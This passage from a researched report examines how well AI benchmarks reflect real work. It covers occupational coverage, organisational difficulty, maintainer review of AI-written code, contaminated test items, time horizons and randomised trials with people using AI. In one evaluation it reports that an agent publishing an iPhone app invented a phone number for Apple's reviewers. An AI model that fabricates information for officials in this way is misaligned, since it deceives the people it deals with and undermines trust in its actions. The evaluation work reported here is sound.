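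Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all. This is its least secure figure, because it combines the matching with other researchers' estimates of how long workers spend on each task, which also came from a language model. Much of that time must go into physical work, such as cooking or lifting patients, that a test on a computer could hardly cover.

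O*NET itself is incomplete. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes TaskNet, a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET, about 13 per occupation. TaskNet's lists matched 75% of O*NET's tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database*. The Stanford researchers were mainly interested in exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks AI could do or speed up. Their finding also matters for audits, because an audit based on O*NET cannot reveal that benchmarks lack a task if O*NET lacks it too.

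Employment is also not always the right comparison, because people may use a model for things that are nobody's job. O*NET lists paid work, so it does not cover a patient asking a chatbot about a rash, or dangers such as loss of control, which the EU's rules on systemic risk address. A set of programming tests may closely match how people use a coding agent while representing the labour market very badly. To find out whether benchmarks resemble what people ask chatbots to do, researchers would have to sort real requests into the same categories as the test items and compare the share in each category.

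### The difficulty around a task

Matching by subject misses another difference between tests and work. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a human resources employee who has to determine service dates after a merger. A service date is the date from which a company counts someone's years of employment.

A test item on this subject might supply the hiring date, the merger date and the rule for combining them, so the model would only have to apply the rule. In a real company, finding the rule may require consulting a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. These sources may contradict each other, some of the information may be confidential, and a deadline affects whom to ask first. The job may therefore take a week, even though the calculation is trivial.

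Barres and colleagues use "technical" for the difficulty of the calculation itself, which remains when somebody has already supplied the goal, the information and the authority to act. A task is organisationally difficult when a worker has to get these things from other people or reconcile them. A task can be difficult in one way and simple in the other. For example, a hard engineering problem with a complete specification is technically difficult but organisationally simple. Giving a routine dose of medicine is technically simple, but a nurse cannot do it until a doctor has ordered the dose and a pharmacist has checked it.

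The researchers drew six organisational conditions from the literature on how companies work and looked for them in 522 prominent benchmarks. They took the benchmarks from two public indices, papers that major conferences had singled out, and the documents that AI developers publish with new models. Claude Opus 5.5 read the paper or web page describing each benchmark and recorded whether its builders mentioned a condition, said the benchmark included it, or reported separate results for it. The model had to support each positive answer with a quotation, and the researchers discarded answers whose quotation they could not find in the text. The examples in the middle column below are invented.

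| Condition | How it might arise in the merger case | Benchmarks that include it, according to their builders |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered or conflicting information | The handbook and the merger agreement give different rules | 66 |
| Changing circumstances | The company amends the agreement halfway through | 45 |
| Competing interests | Employees want the earliest possible date | 44 |
| Timing | The consultant takes four days to reply | 34 |
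| Divided authority | Only the benefits administrator can approve exceptions | 27 |
| Dependence on others' work | Pension staff need the dates and send back corrections | 19 |

Only 118 of the 522 benchmarks (23%) included any of the six conditions, and about half of those included just one. The papers for another 37% mentioned at least one condition, so their builders knew about them but left them out. Benchmarks that did include a condition usually did so in a simple form. For example, authority was often just a written policy in the instructions. Only four benchmarks included the need to get information from colleagues. GDPval, though built from real professional work, included none of the six, because the model works alone with the materials it needs.

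The counts are limited because Claude read the benchmarks' papers, not the test items. A benchmark may contain a step that requires a manager's approval even though its paper never mentions it. When the researchers repeated the main coding for 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94% of the answers about what the benchmarks included. This is evidence of Claude's consistency but not its accuracy, and the paper reports no comparison with independent human coding. Two of the paper's four authors work at Mercor, which would benefit from demand for new kinds of tests.

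Organisational conditions are becoming more common in prominent benchmarks. Only one of the 49 that appeared before 2023 included such a condition, compared with 42 of the 129 from 2026. Barres and colleagues attribute part of the rise to the indices, whose recent versions favour agents. They also examined 523 benchmark papers chosen because they involved organisations or games, and 77% included at least one organisational condition. So researchers know how to build such tests, but developers and journalists seldom quote them.

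A customer service benchmark suggests that the distinction affects results. In τ²-bench (Barres et al.), a model either solves a problem alone or guides a simulated customer through some of the steps. Having to guide the customer reduced the success rate by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini. Both models are now old, and real customers may behave differently from simulated ones. Still, this is the right kind of experiment because it varies the organisational condition while keeping the technical problem roughly the same.

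Leaving organisations out of a test is sometimes reasonable. Barres and colleagues accept that a researcher who wants to measure technical ability may need to keep everything else constant. But it is a mistake to read the score as a forecast of how the model will do in a job.

### Whether software skill carries over

Wang and colleagues mention an obvious defence of the concentration on software. Software is a tool for other work, so an agent that programs well could be useful in almost any office. For example, it can write a short program to compare 400 invoices with a list of bank payments. If this is right, a test of programming indirectly tests much else, and programming's share of the benchmarks should be larger than programmers' share of the workforce.

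Ho and colleagues found that models strong on one benchmark tend to be strong on others, which gives the defence some support. But the correlation covers only existing benchmarks. It may show that coding scores rise with mathematics scores, but so few benchmarks measure success at running a department that it can hardly show a link to that.

Programming also has unusual advantages, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, and an agent can rerun them after every change. There is no such check for the service dates. Once somebody has decided which document prevails and the consultant has replied, an agent could calculate every employee's dates in seconds, but it could not use its coding skill to determine whether the consultant had the authority to settle the question. Software skill therefore probably carries over well to the parts of other jobs that a person can specify and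 check, and less well to the rest.

Researchers could test this by scoring the same models on programming tasks and on other work, such as management tasks, to see whether the programming scores predict the others. If they did, buyers could use coding benchmarks to choose between models for management work, but they would still need separate tests to learn how often the chosen model succeeds at it.

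### What a missing test means

Counts of benchmark items show how much each occupation is tested, but they contain no scores. They therefore can't establish that well-tested occupations are at risk from AI or that untested ones are safe. For example, legal work accounts for 0.3% of agent test items, but that share doesn't show how well a model would perform on more legal tasks.

In Wang and colleagues' records of agents at work, how thoroughly benchmarks cover a field is only loosely related to how well agents perform in it. Success rates fell sharply as tasks became more complex in software, which has the most tests, while agents worked more autonomously on design tasks. The comparison is rough because different benchmarks tested different agents, but it gives no reason to think that agents are weakest in the fields with the fewest tests.

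*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its own accounting benchmark. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts at the four tasks charted, each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average. It would have been a serious mistake to conclude from a lack of accounting tests that models could not do such work.

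The study is small, and its tasks were well defined, so it covers almost only technical difficulty. It did not test whether Claude could find out why a supplier's invoice is missing or persuade a colleague to send it. Here too the question remains open, and it would be just as wrong to assume from the 100% that Claude would succeed.

The office jobs that benchmarks neglect matter most for systemic risk. Suppose law firms across a country give agents the work of their legal secretaries. Many secretaries may lose their jobs if the agents do it well, and thousands of clients could be affected at once if the agents all misread the same kind of court deadline. Benchmark results would not have indicated either outcome in advance.

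## Tests built to resemble real work, and expert checks of the answers

Some benchmark builders have tried to make their tests more like real work by taking tasks from people's jobs or by replacing the automated grader with experts in the field. Switching from automated to expert grading can lower scores substantially, even when the tasks stay the same.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of 296 AI-written changes to three software projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project's official code, reviewed them. The changes were attempts at items from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs much like the Django username item. An automated grader had passed 265 of the changes and failed 31. METR included the failed ones to check whether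 the grader was rejecting good work. It rarely was, since the maintainers would have accepted a failed change for only one of the 27 issues involved.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which changes came from people and which from AI. This time they accepted only 68% of the human ones. They rated around 85% of the human changes as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. To account for the 68% rate, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted received an adjusted score of 50%.

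On this scale, acceptance was on average 24 points below the automated score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. The baseline is the weakest part of the calculation because it rests on only 47 changes and could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be roughly 17 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with one of 81%, which is sizeable in either case.

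Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests: the change did not really fix the reported problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. In the Django case, a model might add a special check for line breaks in two places instead of correcting the faulty pattern. The tests would pass, but a maintainer might well reject the change. The types of failure shifted as models improved. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was little higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures involved only poor code quality, where the earlier model had failed the tests.

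Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again. METR says its result does not show a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and better instructions might remove many of the style complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point figure should not be applied to current agents. Acceptance also seemed to be rising more slowly than the automated score, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

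The difference between the two standards does carry over. A buyer who reads "60% of issues solved" will probably imagine 60% of issues closed, but for these models the figure would have been far lower. METR thinks this difference makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed down experienced developers in its early 2025 trial.

### Faulty items

Tests built from real projects also inherit those projects' unresolved problems. On the 731 public items of SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark built from real software projects, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI for a time recommended it as a harder replacement for SWE-bench Verified, after finding design faults and contamination in the older test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company went back to check the items themselves.

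An automated filter first flagged 286 items as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 items (27% of the benchmark) as broken. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed every flagged item and classed 249 (34%) as broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither check covered the 445 items that the filter had not flagged.

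Some faulty tests lower scores by requiring details that the instructions never mention, so they fail code that works. Others raise scores by checking too little, so a partial repair can pass. If no model could pass a broken item, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken items. It could have done so because the tests were too weak, because it guessed the missing requirement, or because it had seen the original code.

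OpenAI attributes the problem to building items from bug reports and tests that people wrote for each other, often in the middle of a long discussion. The discussion contained whatever was missing from the report, so an item built from the report alone looks realistic but may be unfair. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write items specifically for testing models.

### Judging the work of 44 occupations

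OpenAI's *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, extends this approach well beyond software. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The builders chose the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector, except in one sector that yielded only four. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with files attached, and an expert's finished product. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

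An automated grader can't easily mark a slide deck or a care plan, so GDPval's main measure is a blind comparison. Another expert from the same occupation sees the request and two unlabelled products, one by a person and one by a model, and decides which is better. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The public results come from 220 of the tasks. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard reports both a model's share of wins and its share of wins plus ties, which buyers can easily confuse.

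In the first round, in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Models lost most often because they did not fully follow the instructions. Some failures were easy to fix, so the first result depended partly on how well the test was set up. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points after Patwardhan and colleagues improved its tools and told it to check its work thoroughly and view its pages as images.

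Two experts comparing the same pair of products agreed only 71% of the time, so much of what the win rate measures must be taste. The win rate also counts every loss the same, whether the cause is an ugly chart or a wrong drug dose. The requests supply all the context a model needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context.

### What a fall on new tasks shows

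The 220 public tasks have been online since 2025, and anyone can train a model on them. Mercor has scored models on these tasks and on a held-out set that developers have not seen.

| Model | Public tasks | Held-out tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
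| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

Contamination may not explain the whole fall in scores. The new tasks may be harder than the old ones, or the grading stricter, and either would lower the scores of a model that had never seen a GDPval task. The change in ranking is more informative than the fall itself. Fable 5 came last of the five models on the public tasks and first on the held-out ones, which would not happen if the extra difficulty affected all models equally. Either contamination or practice on similar material inflated the other four models' scores on the public tasks, or the new tasks happen to suit Fable 5.

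A fairly simple way to separate these explanations is to test a model trained before GDPval came out. It cannot have seen GDPval's tasks, so any fall in its score must come from the new tasks or the grading. The additional fall in newer models' scores would roughly measure how much exposure to the old tasks had helped them. Mercor gains from doubts about public tests, but someone choosing between these five models would still do better to rely on the held-out column.

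### Why tests of real jobs disagree

Anyone who looks for a single figure for how much real work AI can do will find several, and they are far apart.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tested agents on whole freelance projects. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results, and they accepted 2.5% of the best agent's projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is a baseline rather than a current estimate.

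In June 2026 researchers at UC Berkeley published Agents' Last Exam, which contains 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), the assignments include preparing legal filings, building financial models and designing parts for manufacture. An agent gets credit for an assignment only if its product is complete and correct. The best system, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of the assignments. On the hardest tier it completed 8.6%, and the average across all systems was 2.6%. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.5, so its score is probably already out of date as a measure of the best systems.

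The third figure is much higher. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group, 2026) reports more than 17,000 ratings of AI answers by people who had worked in the relevant jobs. The researchers wrote realistic examples of O*NET tasks and gave them to more than 40 models. The workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it, with 7 meaning "minimally sufficient" without edits. By the third quarter of 2025, leading models reached that level about 65% of the time on tasks that take a person three to four hours.

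The 26% and 65% figures differ mostly because the two studies define success differently. The Berkeley test fails a product for one missing part, while Mertens and colleagues count an answer as minimally sufficient if a manager would let it through. Mertens and colleagues also report results for stricter thresholds, which allows a comparison within a single study. For a task that takes a person an hour, they estimate from fitted curves that the success rate across all models is roughly 63% for sufficient work, 52% for work of average quality and 28% for superior work.

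The MIT group first had GPT-4 remove any task on which AI seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of a worker's time. That makes sense for a study of text-based work, but it means that the 65% is a success rate on tasks that already looked suitable for AI, not on all work. Mertens and colleagues warn against reading it as the share of jobs that AI could automate.

A low score also doesn't always mean that a person would do better. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of human work that their own projects had accepted. If other professionals took the Berkeley test under the same all-or-nothing rule, some would also fail, and their score would make the 26% easier to interpret.

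### Waves and tides

The MIT study also bears on how much warning society would get. In METR's earlier work on software, a model's success rate fell steeply as tasks got longer. If that holds for work in general, a modest advance can take models from failing nearly all tasks of one kind to completing nearly all of them, leaving the people who do that work little time to adapt. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. They found a much more gradual decline. From a starting success rate of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowered the rate by only about 8 percentage points. They describe this as a rising tide, in which models get gradually better at tasks of every length.

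Steady improvement can still be fast. If recent trends continue, the researchers expect models to complete most of these text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient level 80% to 95% of the time by 2029. Near-perfect results would take several years longer, which matters in jobs where a single error can have serious consequences.

The relationship between task length and success may be less flat than it appears. The workers estimated how long each task takes, and errors in those estimates would make any real relationship look weaker than it is. Success rates also varied widely between fields, from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the sample contained only tasks that involve text. In about a quarter of job families, success fell clearly with task length, in the worst case by about 23 percentage points for a tenfold increase. Some occupations might therefore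 experience something closer to a wave.

### A few long tasks, watched closely

All the tests so far use many tasks, which limits how long and expensive each task can be. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for open-world evaluations, which give an agent one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting with real services and customers. People may step in when the agent gets stuck on something irrelevant to the ability under study, such as a check meant to keep out bots. The researchers then read the agent's records in detail instead of reporting a percentage.

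For their first attempt, they asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Beyond writing the app, which was the easy part, the agent had to sign it, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, when it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The exercise cost about $1,000. Development accounted for only $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

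The records also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A pass-or-fail test would have counted the published app as a success without detecting this. The invented number may matter more than the app's publication to somebody deciding whether to let agents deal with officials or customers.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single run can't show whether the agent would succeed nine times in ten or was lucky. Nor can it be used to rank two agents, since the difference between runs may be larger than the difference between agents. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent did itself, and because the internet changes, a repeat a year later is a different test. The researchers value the method mainly as an early warning, because if an agent can do something once under favourable conditions, many people may soon be able to have it done cheaply.

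This also corrects an error in ordinary benchmarks. An agent may fail a task it could do because it hits a usage limit or a button doesn't respond, and nobody will fix such problems across hundreds of runs. The score then understates what the agent could do for a user willing to help it past the obstacle.

### When a test runs out of hard items

Benchmarks also understate ability when models have solved nearly every problem in them. A model that scores 98% might be slightly or vastly better than one that scores 96%, and the test can't show which.

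METR's best-known measure was meant to avoid this. People first do a set of software tasks, and the time they take serves as a measure of each task's difficulty. METR then fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that the wide range of difficulty allows comparisons between models years apart, which an ordinary percentage does not. METR (2026) explains that a five-hour horizon means the model can replace five hours of human labour half the time, usually in far less time than a person would need. The name misleads many people into thinking that the model can work alone for five hours.

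The measure works only while some tasks are too hard for the model. If the longest tasks in the set take 16 hours and a model completes 95% of them, the length at which it would complete 50% is somewhere beyond 16 hours, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve rather than on observed failures at that length. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which helped briefly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty.

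The next model was already too capable for the task set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally but concluded that the forecast had been much too cautious.

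In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It covers abilities that matter for AI research and development, which they also describe in the title as "getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR had to estimate how long people would take over the longest tasks, since few experts will spend weeks on a test item. These estimates make the top of the scale, where the newest models are, less certain.

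METR's time-horizon trend is good evidence of rapid progress, but it is much weaker support for a statement such as "this model can do 12-hour tasks". *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for errors in the human completion times. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Another reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

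The November update also includes tasks that nobody can mark automatically, and the gains on these look smaller. METR asked models to design new evaluations, which its researchers then judged. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two judgements are only loosely consistent, but by either one the newer models are close to being useful at a job that models could not do at all until recently. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

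Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the longest horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, according to internal data from OpenAI and Google, with the length that METR's trend implies for models of the same general ability. The implied lengths were 33 and 41 times as long. However, METR did not measure these implied horizons, which are extrapolations, and its tasks differ from those in the company data. The ratios are compatible with the finding that tests run out of hard items, because a benchmark can be too easy to measure how good a model is at well-specified tasks and still greatly overstate how well it does with messy ones.

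### Effects on the person using the model

Tests like these do well on the first of the four steps, from the score to the real task. GDPval, the Berkeley test and the MIT study use tasks close to the real work, and the maintainers applied the standard the work has to meet. Testing the second step, from the task to the result when a person uses the system, requires people to use the system, but most of these tests include people only as judges.

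Patwardhan and colleagues covered part of the second step by calculation. They imagined an expert who tries the model, checks the answer and does the job alone if the answer isn't good enough. In a simple version, a seven-hour job with a one-hour check and a model that succeeds half the time takes 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours on average, a saving of 2.5 hours. If the model succeeds only one time in ten, the average is 7.3 hours, which is longer than doing the job without it. These figures hold only if the expert recognises every bad answer. An expert who missed some would appear to save more time but would produce worse work.

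Effects on the user's own wellbeing and habits are even harder to test. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tried to do so on a large scale in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, published in October. They collected 809 measures of how a model behaves towards people, such as whether it helps a student reason towards an answer or simply supplies it. A second AI model played a teenager or an adult in six-turn conversations with the model under test, and a third model judged the transcripts. The researchers ran 48,540 conversations with ten leading models, six for each combination of measure and model.

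Models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that tested for it, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the others. The simulated users had goals designed to put the model under pressure, and the benchmark does not measure how often real users do the same. The second figure is therefore not an estimate of how often chatbots harm people in real conversations. Human experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, a respectable rate for questions as contested as where kindness becomes flattery.

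Six turns can reveal patterns that a single question can't. For example, a model may give sensible advice at first but yield after the user has insisted three times. But emotional dependence and loss of skill develop in real people over months, so a short conversation with a simulated teenager can't show them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues chose behaviours that earlier research had linked to good or bad outcomes, so a poor score is a reason to look for harm among real users, which would require following them over time.

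None of these tests covers the third or fourth step. The app experiment comes closest, because the agent had to deal with a real company's procedures. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before making it public, and warned that app stores should prepare for agents that submit spam in large numbers. One more app makes no difference to Apple's reviewers, but a hundred thousand might overwhelm them. Whether that happens depends on how many people use agents to submit apps and how Apple responds.

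## Randomised trials with people using AI

To measure uplift, researchers must observe people doing a task with AI and estimate how they would have done without it. The same person can't do the same task both with and without AI at once, so the estimate has to come from comparing different people or different tasks.

Comparing work that people chose to do with AI to work they chose to do without it can be very misleading. Suppose an office finds that letters written with AI take 10 minutes and other letters take 30. If staff use AI mostly for routine letters, which would take 12 minutes by hand, AI saves 2 minutes per letter, not 20. In a randomised trial, chance decides which letters staff write with AI. The two groups then have a similar mix of routine and difficult letters, and are similar in everything else that affects the time, including things nobody thought to record. The difference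 between their average times is an estimate of uplift. A benchmark can't provide this estimate because it has no comparison group and usually no user.

It also matters what people do with a model's answers. Let m be the chance that the model gives a user the right answer, a the chance that the user adopts a right answer, and r the chance that the user gets there anyway when the model does not. The user is then right with probability

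m × a + (1 − m) × r

At best, a benchmark estimates m, how often the model is right, and it does so under favourable conditions because its questions are usually complete and clearly worded. Users who never find the right answer alone will be right 45% of the time if their model is right 90% of the time and they adopt half of its right answers. They will be right 63% of the time with a model that is right only 70% of the time but explains itself well enough that they adopt 90% of its right answers.

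### Medical advice for the public

In an Oxford-led trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested chatbots as medical advisers (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them one or two of ten invented cases, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. They randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

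When the researchers gave the full cases directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would do so.

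The transcripts show where the relevant conditions got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Users who put one in their final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Much of the drop in performance between the full case and the conversation came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Users mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

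Even when a relevant condition came up in conversation, at most about half of users included it in their answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Users left out relevant conditions partly because they listed fewer conditions than the models mentioned. But a patient gains little from a model that suggests two conditions if they can't tell which one to take seriously.

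Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using those models, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. When a second AI model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results for each case were unrelated to theirs. This is a reason for caution about tests such as ImpactBench, which also rely on simulated users.

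The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might read the answers more carefully or panic. The cases also involved common conditions, for which an internet search works fairly well. All three models are now old, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit, and only another trial with people could settle that.

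### A trial that followed patients

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the strongest evidence of benefit in tasks such as reading scans comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the breast screening trial, in which researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The software only analyses mammograms, so it is not a general-purpose model, but the trial measured what happened to real patients.

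Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which AI software sent images with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. The software also helped the radiologists make decisions. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The rate of false alarms was the same.

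Finding more cancers is not always beneficial, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a fall of 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the difference was not statistically significant and AI may have had no effect.

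ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the 12% as an established reduction. What the trial did establish is more modest. Its designers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and the upper limit of 18% falls just inside that margin. This is still useful to a health service that is short of radiologists, because screening with AI required less of their time.

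Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. With the group sizes given in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The sensitivity figures then imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. So screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer were found afterwards. Many of the remaining extra cancers were probably tumours that a later screening would have found, and treating those earlier may help. Some may have been harmless. Longer follow-up would be needed to find out how many were of each kind.

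The software received the whole image, whereas the chatbots depended on what patients chose to mention. The screening programme also had fixed rules for what to do with each risk score. These advantages probably explain some of the difference in results, though the trials differ in too many ways to be sure. Having an expert use the AI does not guarantee better results. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

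### Experienced developers in early 2025

A trial can also measure how long work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects involved. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

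The developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI. This matters because in studies that count lines of code or finished changes, wordier code or work split into smaller pieces can look like higher productivity. The developers also had to get their changes through their projects' normal review. METR's maintainers later rejected many AI-written changes in this kind of review.

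Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast a time saving of 24%, and after finishing they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Outside economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and outside machine-learning researchers 38%. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. They stressed that many were specific to expert developers working on mature projects with high standards.

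This result concerns AI models that have long since been replaced, and it might not have held everywhere even at the time. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that, if effects varied between settings as much as they do in medical and economic trials, repeated trials could have found anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more, even with no progress in AI. The finding about beliefs is less dated, because it concerns people's ability to judge their own speed. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, their typical estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the gain is so large, and the developers in the earlier trial had been wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

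### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimated a time saving of 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% saving to a 9% loss for the returning developers and from a 15% saving to a 9% loss for the new ones. METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI.

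An invented example shows how such reluctance lowers the estimate:

1. A developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI. The other two would take 20 hours each by hand but only two hours with AI.
2. The coin toss might forbid AI, so the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the study.
3. The researchers toss a coin for each of the eight remaining tasks. The average time is two hours on both sides, so they find no saving.
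4. On all ten tasks together, AI would have reduced the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%.

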